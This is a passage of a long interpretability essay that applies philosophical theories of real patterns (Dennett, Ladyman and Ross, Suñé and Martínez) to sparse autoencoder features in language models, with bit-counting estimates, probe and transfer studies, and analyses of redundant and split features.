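Fragments, strokes and whole digits can all be real patterns in the same images. They don't conflict, because a digit consists of strokes and a stroke consists of fragments. Jones and Brown don't disagree about the dots either, because Brown's pattern is bar code with a further pattern added.

The mixtures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found are a harder case. With only five features active, they describe the artificial data better than the true features do, but nothing in the process that generated the data corresponds to them. Dennett's criterion doesn't exclude them, but comparing total lengths counts against them, provided the comparison includes SAEs with a higher L0.

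Even when the errors are counted, the result for a single feature still depends on the operating point. Suppose a feature in the GPT-2 example removes error equal to 0.2% of the total variance. If the other active features leave an error of 7%, it removes 2.9% of what remains, which is below the 3.8% needed to save more bits than it adds. If they leave 4%, it removes 5% and passes. Anyone who claims that a feature is real should therefore report the operating point at which it passed, and the claim is more credible if the feature passes over a wide range of operating points.

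## Testing whether the saving carries over to new data

A feature can save bits at every reasonable operating point and still be an accident of the text that researchers used. Ladyman and Ross therefore add a requirement to Dennett's account. They say a real pattern must also be projectible, meaning that it supports correct predictions about cases outside the data used to find it.

### Rainforest realism

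This requirement belongs to a wider view about what exists, called rainforest realism, which holds that the objects of every science can be real, each at its own scale. Ross named the view in 2000, and he and Ladyman developed it in their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). It opposes the view of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that we should believe in whatever our best overall scientific theory refers to, and pictured a theory that refers only to physical objects and sets of them. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, a chapter for the new collection on Dennett's paper, Ladyman objects that this "desert landscape" leaves out almost everything that scientists study. A gas, for example, is real at the scale of a bottle, where three quantities describe the behaviour of roughly 10²³ particles fairly well. A few particles in a vast space are not a gas, even though the particles still exist.

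Even a permissive view of what exists needs a rule for what counts as real. In *Emerging into the Rainforest*, Franklin and Robertson discuss the trout-turkey, an object made up of one trout and one turkey. There are reliable biological generalisations about trout and about turkeys, but none about trout-turkeys. If the trout half has a parasite, we can infer nothing about the turkey half. The neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is similar, because we can infer little about its response to cars from its response to cats.

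### The definition

Ladyman and Ross's definition has two clauses. Slightly simplified, a pattern P is real if and only if

1. P is projectible; and
2. P has a model that carries information about some pattern D, in an encoding with less logical depth than D's bit map, and no physically possible device could compute D from another real pattern that has less logical depth than P.

According to Suñé and Martínez, one thing projects another if the second can be computed from the first. For example, the present positions and velocities of the planets project the position of Mars next year, because we can compute it from them using the equations of gravity. The equations are projectible because they also work for starting positions that nobody has observed. In terms of program length, x projects y if a program given x as input needs almost no further bits to output y.

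Carrying information is a weaker relation, which requires only that the shortest program for y be shorter when x is available. A library of speech statistics doesn't contain any particular recording, but it allows a shorter program for one. Similarly, a single SAE feature never determines a whole activation vector, but it may save a few bits in describing one. The definition mentions models because we can sometimes access a pattern only through a model of it, as with the interior of the Sun.

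Logical depth is the number of steps that the shortest program for a string takes to produce it. The first million digits of π are deep because a short program can print them but must calculate for a long time. A million coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program, though long, only copies them out. Depth thus measures the kind of calculation saved in Dennett's chess example, which his own definition does not count.

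Counting steps also helps with the problem that the shortest description of the activations is the text plus the network. To compute the activations at layer 8 of the small GPT-2 from the text, a receiver has to run eight layers with about 7 million weights each, which takes at least 57 million multiplications per token. Decoding 65 active SAE features takes about 50,000. The SAE's code is much longer than the text, but the receiver can turn it into activations with about a thousandth of the work. Suñé and Martínez nevertheless replace depth with Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure in work on real patterns.

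The last part of the definition is meant to exclude redundant patterns, though Suñé and Martínez show that it lets some of them in.

Taken literally, projection requires perfect prediction, but Ladyman now says that the real patterns of science are lossy, so the underlying system can be recovered from them only approximately or probabilistically. Under Boyle's law, for instance, the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature, but real gases fit the law only approximately, and only when the volume changes slowly. By this standard, a feature has to improve predictions of new activations but need not make them exact.

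### Why a lookup table fails

Ladyman and Ross require a projectible pattern to work for many unobserved inputs because a device could otherwise store a single rule of the form "given x, output y". Suñé and Martínez object that this requirement doesn't exclude such devices. Many inputs can be combined into one long input, and their correct outputs into one long output, so a device could still store that single pair. They therefore require the device to be very short.

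A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 takes 11 million bits, because there are a million pairs and each sum takes 11 bits. The table is just as large if we call the million pairs one input. A program that adds is far shorter, so we can still tell it from the table by counting the bits in each device.

A second defence is to fix the device before choosing the inputs, so that nobody can build the right answers into it. A table with entries only for the 128-token sequences in the original data is useless on new text, because almost none of those sequences recur. New data can therefore expose a fault that researchers miss when they leave the dictionary out of the description length.

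### More than one kind of measurement

Ladyman adds that scientists usually accept that an object exists only when several independent kinds of measurement point to it, which he calls triangulation. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, but the idea won acceptance because of magnetic patterns on the ocean floor. Some physicists, including Henri Poincaré, doubted that atoms existed until entirely different methods gave matching values for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter.

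For this reason Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model of science. We can identify a glider only from the states of the cells, whereas temperature appears in many different contexts. The Life world also has one privileged level of description, with a finite number of cells that determine everything else exactly, while science has no such complete bit map.

We can check a feature against more kinds of evidence than we can a glider. For the Arabic-script feature, we can examine the activations, the script of the text, and how the model's predictions change when we subtract the feature. These three could disagree, so their agreement is informative. Compressing more activations of the same kind gives only the first kind of evidence.

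Ladyman also stresses that no scientific model works everywhere. A real pendulum follows the simple equation only approximately and for a limited time. Ray optics fails when light meets objects about as small as its wavelength, but wave optics explains why. A feature that works only on English prose can therefore be a real pattern in English prose. The claim that it is real becomes suspicious if researchers can state its limits only after each failure.

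### Objections to the theory

In *Every Thing Must Go*, Ladyman and Ross argue that theories sometimes predict new phenomena because they describe the world's modal structure, meaning relations that would also hold in untested cases. In *Protecting rainforest realism* (2010), Kyle Stanford objects that this restates the success instead of explaining it. Ladyman and Ross reply that believing in modal structure affects research, because it gives scientists a reason to recover old laws as approximations of new ones, as Einstein did with the classical equation for gravity. That is a good reason to hold the belief, but it doesn't explain why the predictions succeed. Likewise, calling a feature real doesn't explain why it keeps saving bits. An explanation would have to identify what in the text or the network maintains the regularity.

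Stanford also gives an example of a successful prediction from a mistaken theory. J. F. Meckel predicted that human embryos have gill slits at some stage, because he thought that embryos repeat the adult forms of simpler animals. The slits turned up, but biologists later rejected the theory. Ladyman and Ross reply that the theory was an over-generalisation from limited observations and never a description of structure. That distinction is convenient in hindsight, but someone testing a feature needs to draw it before any failure.

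Humphreys complains that Ladyman and Ross refuse to say what makes a structure physical and not merely mathematical, though they admit that they would like to know. He also thinks that they give fundamental physics too much authority, since many areas of physics don't depend on its details. Neither point matters much for features, because the activations are definite data whatever structure ultimately is.

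Hawley raises the more important question of whether individual objects are supposed to be real patterns or only devices for keeping track of them. She can't tell, and Ladyman and Ross concede that their account of structure is incomplete. "Feature" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a direction in a dictionary or the regularity that the direction picks out. If further training rotates the activations, the old direction may stop picking out the regularity even though the regularity survives along a new one.

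### Four tests for a feature

The requirement of projectibility can be turned into tests that take a feature progressively further from the data in which researchers found it:

1. new text from the same source;
2. text of a different kind, such as another language or another style of request;
3. a fine-tuned version of the same model, meaning one that has had further training for a particular purpose;
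4. something other than activations, such as a label that people give to the text or the model's later output.

For the first three, researchers can freeze the feature's direction and its code, then compare the number of bits needed with and without it. But the average saving can mislead if the feature becomes rarer. Suppose an Arabic-script feature saves 8 bits on each token where it is active, as in the earlier example, and its code is designed for it to be active on 2% of tokens. Encoding its state then takes 5.64 bits when it is active and 0.03 when it isn't. On new text with the same share of Arabic, the feature saves an average of 0.019 bits per token. On text without any Arabic, it adds 0.029 bits per token because it is never active, not because the regularity has broken down. The saving per active token, about 2.4 bits here, is therefore worth reporting too.

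The easiest test is to use new text from the same source, but wrong features can pass it. Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data that an SAE can account for most of the variance even when most of its features are wrong. More samples from the same source would hardly change this, so the test can detect memorisation but not a stable mixture.

### Probes against simple baselines

Most evidence for the fourth test comes from probes trained to predict a label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 data sets of short or long texts, each labeled "yes" or "no" on a question such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They took the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. An SAE probe used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed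 most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were five standard methods applied without an SAE, including logistic regression, which learns a weight for every activation.

The team measured accuracy as the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To avoid choosing methods based on their test results, they picked the method that did best on validation examples for each data set, then scored it on separate test examples. If SAE probes add something, including them among the available methods should raise the average test score. SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 data sets, but the average test score fell slightly.

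The team expected a few meaningful features to help when the data were poor, so they then cut the training examples to as few as two, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful overall improvement in any of these conditions.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage on one data set for SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 data sets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

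These results count against the usefulness of SAEs for classification, but not against projectibility. As Peng and colleagues point out, an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. Logistic regression also fits a new direction to the labels, while the SAE's directions were fixed without them. A feature can therefore predict new cases well and still score lower than logistic regression. A single feature distinguished places in Italy from others with a score of 0.989, so the regularity carried over to a new task, even though the feature's automatically written label, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was wrong.

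Other successes had the wrong explanation, like Meckel's gill slits. One feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's with a score of 0.82, but it was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. In that data set, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The feature presumably describes punctuation correctly everywhere, but the claim that it detects AI writing would fail on new data.

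### Text of a different kind

Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on eight data sets and tested them on altered versions. They translated some texts into another language, changed the form of names in others and swapped historical figures for cartoon characters. SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression did.

One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at telling whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". Its score fell to 0.64 after translation into French because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The team tried the phrase in 15 languages other than English, and the feature was less active on all of them than on English.

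This counts against the projectibility of the label, which implies that the feature responds to the idea of a living room. The feature still seems to describe an English phrase reliably, and it may save bits wherever that phrase occurs. A narrower label that named only the English phrase would correctly predict that the feature is inactive on French text.

The team checked whether irrelevant features were the main problem. They had a language model rank eight features by their relevance to the task, then used only the most relevant ones. In two tasks this raised the score on the altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052, which is small compared with what the probes had lost. The more serious problem was that relevant features didn't carry over.

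In one contrary result, a feature that responds to ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models judged, by majority vote, that about 25% of the labels in a sample were wrong. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, though the two were about equally accurate over the whole sample. The feature may track grammar better than the labels do. But logistic regression had much more freedom to learn the labels' mistakes, so we should expect the feature to have some advantage on those sentences. The judges were also language models and may share errors with the model under study.

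### Harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported results on the more practical task of detecting requests for help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals, but the test set used different ones. It also had new kinds of harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

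A linear probe on the full activations scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE feature fit even the training examples well. A probe on about 20 features was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind but clearly worse on the shifted ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap.

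The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which let each probe use every feature at once. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations on new examples of the same kind, but 0.048 lower on the shifted ones. After further training on conversations, the gaps were 0.0024 and 0.039.

This is the strongest evidence in the report against projectibility, because it doesn't depend on choosing a few features. The part of the activations that the SAE leaves out hardly matters for familiar examples but matters much more for unfamiliar ones. This evidence concerns the dictionary as a whole, so it doesn't show which features fail. The team also didn't measure bits. If the sender transmits the errors too, the receiver loses nothing, and the features might still save some bits on the shifted data.

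Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for why the sparse probes were weak. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. The SAE may have missed some of those concepts or learned them badly. Or it may represent accidental clues just as well as relevant ones, so that training a sparse probe doesn't favor the right features. Only a failure to learn the model's concepts would count against the features themselves. The team nevertheless decided to give SAE research lower priority, citing other negative results as well as its own.

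The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disagreed with the usual reading of such experiments. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed the activations into understandable features might not give probes that generalise better. He thought the experiments test whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a question about SAEs. One of the researchers replied that it would have been acceptable for the SAE probes to do slightly worse than the best probes, but that a large gap suggests the SAE didn't find the right concepts.

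Marks's argument is convincing for the comparison with linear probes, but it doesn't explain why the reconstructions lose more information on the shifted data, since the probes on the reconstructions weren't sparse. An SAE that captured everything in the activations would not have this loss.

Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that correlates at 0.98 with what people mean by harmful intent. An SAE that found this concept would describe the model correctly but predict human labels less well than a probe trained on them. The commenter proposed predicting something the model does instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That seems a better version of the fourth test than predicting human labels if the aim is to judge whether a feature belongs to the network.

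### From base models to chat models

Companies usually train a base model to predict text and then fine-tune it into a chat model. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on each version of Mistral-7B and tried both SAEs on both models. They measured how much worse each model predicted text when an SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations at a middle layer.

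The table adds an estimate of the bits saved per token, compared with sending the exact activations without features. The estimate assumes 7 bits per strength, a code that ignores order, and 4,096 independent, normally distributed activations with equal variance. It includes the bits for the errors but not for the dictionary.

| SAE trained on | Applied to | Average active features | Variance explained | Increase in prediction loss | Estimated bits saved |
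|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 | 1,590 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 | 820 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 | 1,590 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 | 450 |

The base SAE works almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE when measured by prediction loss. But the estimated saving is more than two thirds smaller, because the base SAE uses more features and still leaves a larger error. These figures are rough because real activations are correlated. Some of the drop may also come from the encoder, since a better search might find combinations of the same directions that take fewer bits to describe. Still, the comparison suggests that a pattern can weaken considerably with little change in prediction loss.

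These figures exclude unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the first token of a text or at line breaks. An SAE from the other model reconstructs them very badly. Further training on 5 million tokens fixed this, giving an SAE about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million.

Transfer also worked for a small Qwen model but failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the two versions. That failure is only weak evidence against the original features, because a real pattern in a network need not survive large changes to the network. Success is also limited evidence, since fine-tuning may have barely changed the activations. Tracking individual features would be more informative. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a later study of other fine-tuned models, found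 signs that some features may carry over even when the SAE as a whole does badly.

Features can also carry over between models of different sizes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a linear map with an offset from one model's activations to another's, then used it to transfer the weights of SAEs. The directions change but the regularity persists, which separates the two meanings of "feature". Describing the map also takes bits, but relatively few. A map between spaces of 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million numbers, while a dictionary of 131,072 features in the larger space has 537 million. Since the two models are trained separately, a feature that transfers is less likely to be an accident of one network, though it could still come from text in both models' training data.

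### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In a probing task, someone already knows the concept and can collect examples of it, so there are many good alternatives to an SAE. In other tasks, people are trying to find the concept. For example, to learn what makes readers click on headlines, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an SAE did, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

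The distinction explains much of the conflicting evidence about usefulness, but success at discovery doesn't establish that a feature is projectible. Once researchers hypothesize that headlines about surprise get more clicks, they can label new headlines for surprise directly and ignore the feature. Peng and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an unreliable feature then does no lasting harm. Labeling directly also means that the later check tests the concept and not the SAE feature, which only had to suggest a hypothesis worth checking.

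Explaining a model's own behaviour can provide a more direct test. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, and the second line ended in "rabbit". The feature therefore predicted a word several tokens later, and further experiments that intervened on the model independently confirmed that it had planned the rhyme. This is close to what Ladyman means by triangulation, though it is one example, and the method that found the feature differed slightly from an SAE.

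## Checking that a single feature is not redundant

If a dictionary shortens the description of new text, that is only weak evidence for any particular feature in it, because the good features can make up for many that add nothing. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied over 600 SAEs with about 4,000 to 128,000 features each. They found that the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total feature strength on an input.

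Ladyman and Ross had a similar worry about patterns in general. Their non-redundancy principle is to accept all and only the patterns needed to reconstruct the data completely. Suñé and Martínez use a counterexample to show why the definition of a real pattern doesn't enforce this principle.

### A pattern padded with noise

The definition, stated in terms of program length, requires that a pattern carry some information about a dataset D and that no simpler pattern be enough to reproduce D in full.

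Suppose A1, A2 and A3 are random strings of 200 MB each. Joining them gives a 600 MB string, A, and writing A twice gives D, which is 1,200 MB long. Because A is random, the shortest program for D takes about 600 MB. A candidate pattern, Q, consists of A1 followed by 200 MB of random digits unrelated to D.

| Pattern available | Its length | Program still needed to produce D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 MB |
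| A1 | 200 MB | 400 MB |
| Q | 400 MB | 400 MB |
| A | 600 MB | about 54 bytes |

Q carries as much information about D as A1 does, because a program can discard Q's noise and keep A1. Q also meets the other condition, since it is 400 MB long and nothing under 600 MB can reproduce D. So Q counts as real, although half of it is noise. The definition fails to exclude Q because it compares Q only with patterns that reproduce all of D, which A1 doesn't. Any string shorter than 600 MB counts as real if it carries some information about D.

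One might try discarding the longer of any two informative patterns. But that would discard A1 in favour of the first half of A2, which describes a different part of D. The shorter pattern has to supply the same information, and not merely some information. Suñé and Martínez therefore call Q dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

Here K(P) is the Kolmogorov complexity of P, and K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it can use P as input. The equation means that Q does not shorten the program once P is available. The inequality ensures that we keep the simpler pattern. With A1 as P, both sides of the equation are about 400 MB and A1 is simpler than Q, so Q is dispensable. Under the repaired definition, a pattern is real if it carries information about some dataset and is not dispensable for that dataset.

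This definition is still more permissive than the principle. Nobody who has A needs A1 to reconstruct D, but A1 stays on the list because A is more complex and so can't displace it. The same is true of every long piece of A. Suñé and Martínez want A1 to count, since researchers who had found only A1 would have learned something valuable about D. Their definition therefore removes padding but doesn't produce a minimal list of patterns. They also leave open whether a pattern should have to be non-redundant to count as real.

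### Leaving one feature out

We can apply the definition by comparing two dictionaries, the full dictionary Q and the same dictionary without the feature, P. P is simpler than Q, so Q is dispensable if it saves nothing once P is available. We can't compare the feature itself with the rest of its dictionary, because the rest is far more complex than one feature.

With real activations the equation will almost never hold exactly, since nearly any direction removes a little error. A two-part code provides a threshold, because the feature has to save more bits than it takes to describe. The test is then:

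1. Choose new text, a precision for the strengths and a code for the errors.
2. Count the bits for the directions, the active features with their strengths, and the errors.
3. Delete one feature, let the others readjust their strengths, and count again.
4. Pass the feature if the total has gone up.

### The break-even point

To estimate how much error a feature must remove to pass, we can count the bits needed to report it. Suppose the feature is active on one token in 1,000 in a layer of GPT-2 with 768 activations. Reporting that it is active takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and reporting its strength takes 7 bits at the precision that Ayonrinde and colleagues use, which makes about 17 bits per firing. Reporting its absence on the other 999 tokens adds 1.4 bits altogether, for a total of about 18.4.

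Suppose also that the errors are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction. If the feature removes a share s of the squared error on a token, it saves

(768/2) log₂ (1/(1 − s)) bits

This equals 18.4 bits when s is about 3.3%. Storing the feature's direction takes another 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number, and we can spread these bits over all the tokens on which the feature is active.

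| Firings in the data | Bits per firing, with the direction | Share of the error it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 633 | 68% |
| 100 | 80 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 3.4% |

The 3.3% threshold is demanding. An arbitrary direction contains on average 1/768 of the squared error, or 0.13%, so the feature has to remove about 25 times as much, which requires a strength about five times the typical error along its direction. Random errors would be that large on fewer than one token in a million, so a feature that breaks even on one new token in 1,000 is very unlikely to be describing noise.

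These figures are averages. The sender can leave the feature out on tokens where it removes little error, so a feature that averages less than 3.3% may still pass if it removes enough error on other tokens. Real errors also vary more in some directions than in others, and removing the same amount of error saves more bits in directions where errors are usually small.

Published results suggest that many firings save fewer bits than they take to send. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained top-k SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2. Going from 32 to 48 active features reduced the unexplained variance from 13.8% to 11.8%. Under the assumptions above, that saves about 87 bits per token, but sending the 16 extra features takes about 250, even with a code that ignores order. Going from 64 to 80 saves about 54 bits and takes about 237. The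 SAEs were trained separately, so this isn't a true leave-one-out test, but the extra features each remove only about 1% of the remaining error or less.

### Duplicates and partners

Deleting one feature at a time can give misleading results when features overlap. Delisle and Tan give a simple example in which two features with equal strengths together rebuild an activation of length one, and their directions lie on opposite sides of it, each at an angle θ. Each strength is 1/(2 cos θ), and deleting either feature leaves a squared error of 1/(4 cos² θ). The table also gives the squared error after the remaining feature's strength is readjusted, which is sin² θ.

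| Angle between the two features | Error with one deleted | Same, after readjusting | Error with both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 120° | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 160° | 8.29 | 0.97 | 1 |

Two features at an angle of 0° to each other are duplicates. Each looks dispensable because the other can take over, but deleting both loses everything the pair supplies. Deleting one and then testing the other again avoids this error. At 90°, the credits for the two features add up to exactly what the pair supplies.

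At 160° the features point mostly sideways, and their sideways parts cancel. Deleting one feature leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which is over eight times as bad as deleting both. Readjusting removes most of this excess, but the two features together are still credited with almost twice what the pair contributes.

The reason is that the squared length of a sum of features includes an extra term for every pair, in addition to each feature's own squared length. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) writes out this term, which is twice the product of the two features' strengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The term depends on both features, so there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

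This kind of cancellation is common in SAEs for models with one dominant direction of variance. Delisle and Tan measured the part of each feature's contribution that lies outside that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for a group of features partly aligned with the direction, the squared lengths of these parts added up to 457 times the squared length of their vector sum. For random groups of features, the ratio was about 1.

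This distorts rankings of which features matter. Delisle and Tan set each feature to zero in turn, without readjusting the others, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. About 1% of the features in each model jointly rebuilt the dominant direction, and they received between 2 and 66 times their share of the total importance. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that seemed most important had no match in an SAE trained from another random start.

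The damage from deleting these 50 features one at a time added up to 4.83 nats per prediction (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Deleting a group of 455 features partly aligned with the dominant direction, which should include nearly all of the 50, did only 2.39 nats of damage. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, deleting the top 50 together did about as much damage as deleting them separately did in total, so adding up individual deletions doesn't always overstate the features' combined effect on predictions.

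### The order of removal

Retesting after each deletion solves the problem of duplicates, but the result can depend on which feature is tested first. Suppose three features have directions in one plane, with the middle one 20 degrees from each of the others and the outer two 40 degrees apart, and each feature is active on its own set of tokens. Suppose also that replacing a feature with one 20 degrees away makes the errors larger, so that encoding them takes 4,000 more bits. Replacing it with one 40 degrees away would take about 14,000 more, because the squared error grows with the square of the sine of the angle.

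Deleting a feature saves the 6,144 bits that specify its direction, but replacing it with another feature adds some bits back. Deleting the middle feature first saves about 2,100 bits overall, and then replacing one outer feature with the other would add more bits than it saves. Deleting an outer feature first also saves about 2,100 bits, but the middle feature can then replace the other outer one, which saves about 2,100 more. This order saves about 4,200 bits in total and leaves one feature instead of two.

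One could avoid choosing an order by averaging each feature's credit over every order in which the features could be added. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The features' Shapley values always add up to the right total, but in the earlier table each feature gets half the credit at every angle. The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish two features that can replace each other from two that work only together.

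### Partial information decomposition

Suñé and Martínez point out that it is an open problem in information theory to say when two patterns carry the same items of information. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, is an attempt to solve it. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

- redundant information, which either source supplies alone;
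- information unique to one source;
- information unique to the other;
- synergistic information, which only the two together supply.

If the target is a fair coin toss and both sources are copies of it, the whole bit is redundant. If the sources are two separate fair coin tosses and the target is whether they match, the whole bit is synergistic, because neither toss alone gives any information about the target.

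Leaving out a source measures its unique information plus the synergy, so each source scores zero in the example with copies and the whole bit in the example with matching tosses. Testing a source alone measures its unique information plus the redundancy, so it counts the shared information again for each copy and misses the synergy between the tosses.

We can measure only three quantities, the information each of the two sources provides alone and the information both provide together, and these don't determine the four parts. Determining the parts requires a further definition, and researchers haven't agreed on one. The number of parts also grows very quickly, to 18 for three sources and 7,579 for five, so nobody could use the full decomposition on a dictionary of thousands of features.

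Suñé and Martínez's equation requires only that Q add no information to P, either alone or in combination with P, so we don't need to measure how much of their information is redundant.

### How many features are dead, duplicated or negligible

Dead features, which never activate, fail the test, but they don't harm compression because the sender can leave out their directions. Their number depends heavily on the network. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports that SAEs could be trained without dead features on every language model tested, but that 72% of features were dead on the protein model AlphaFold3 with the same settings as for GPT-2. The main cause is that some activations have a large, nearly constant value, which keeps many features below zero on every input. Subtracting the average activation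 reduced the share of AlphaFold3 features that were dead before training from 98% to under 5%.

Very large dictionaries trained on language models have also had this problem. Zhang and Wang cite a rate of about 65% for an Anthropic SAE with 34 million features and 7% for an OpenAI SAE with 16 million.

Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. They call features dominant if they supply a large share of the total strength. Features in the most dominant quarter of a dictionary typically had 1.64 times as many matches at this threshold as the average feature. In SAEs of the original type, about a fifth of the 100 most dominant features had a match within that quarter.

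But at a similarity of 0.7, one direction can replace only 49% of the other's contribution, measured by squared length. Many of these pairs could therefore pass a leave-one-out test. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) uses a stricter threshold of 0.9, where one direction can replace 81% of the other's contribution.

Similar directions don't imply similar activity either. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two SAEs of different sizes and found that features with similar directions usually had similar activity. The relationship is less reliable within a single dictionary, where Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% of pairs with similar directions were active in largely separate places.

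In one such pair, one feature responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "their" and "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Adding either feature's direction to the activations made the model more likely to predict "aim" in a set of test prompts, and the two had very similar effects on its output overall. However, their similarity is 0.74, so one could replace only 55% of the other's contribution. Whether the pair is redundant therefore depends on how much error the remaining features can remove.

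*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for redundancy in larger groups. In clusters of similar directions, the median number of features per dimension was 2.18 for a GPT-2 SAE and 1.67 for a Mistral-7B SAE, counting only the dimensions needed to capture 80% of a cluster's variance. These ratios don't prove that the extra features are redundant, because three directions in a plane can all be useful if only one is active at a time.

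The best evidence of negligible features comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random initialization. In the main setting, 9.8% of features had a match in at most 5% of the other SAEs. Deleting a random sample of these unstable features hardly changed the variance explained, while deleting a quarter as many stable features reduced it much more. The unstable features are active less than half as often as the stable ones, but four times as many were deleted, so their lower frequency alone doesn't explain the difference.

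Delisle and Tan found the opposite at the very top of their rankings, where the features that seemed most important were the least stable. But across the whole dictionary, importance and stability had a weak positive correlation in every model they tested, so the two results are compatible. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted many features at once, so the small effect is less likely to come from duplicates compensating for one another than it would be in a test that deletes one feature at a time.

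## Deciding when to split, merge or nest features

Whether a feature is redundant depends on which other features the dictionary contains, and larger dictionaries usually contain narrower features. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found features that were active on a single token, such as the "P" in "Pattern", which the tokenizer cuts into "P" and "attern". In larger dictionaries, many P features replaced the single one, a change researchers call feature splitting. Each was active in different contexts and had different effects on the predicted next token.

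The same thing happened with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for all base64 text, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The digit feature was much weaker at predicting further digits, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The team was surprised to find that the third responded to base64 that encodes readable text.

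Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the network really has many P features and that a small dictionary summarises them. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead cite the P features as an example of undesirable splitting, which can fill a dictionary without explaining anything more.

### When splitting shortens the description

Counting bits can settle whether to split a feature. Suppose that a P feature in a GPT-2 layer with 768 activations splits into ten equally common ones. Specifying which one fired takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more bits each time. Storing the nine extra directions takes about 55,000 bits, or 5.5 bits per firing if the P features fire 10,000 times in total. Assuming the errors are normally distributed and equally large in every direction, the split saves bits overall if the narrower directions remove a further 1.6% of the squared error on those tokens. With unlimited data,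 the storage per firing becomes negligible and 0.6% is enough. Many P features can therefore be worth having even if context changes the activations only slightly.

Features can also split without reducing the reconstruction error. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are each either on or off. An SAE can learn one direction for each and use both when A and B occur together, or it can learn three features that are never active together, one each for A alone, B alone and the combination. The reconstruction is the same, but the second dictionary always has a lower L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the two dictionaries' description lengths in bits by adding up the entropies of the separate features. The table applies their formulas to features that are each present on 10% of tokens.

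| A and B occur together on | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits per token, two features | Bits per token, three features |
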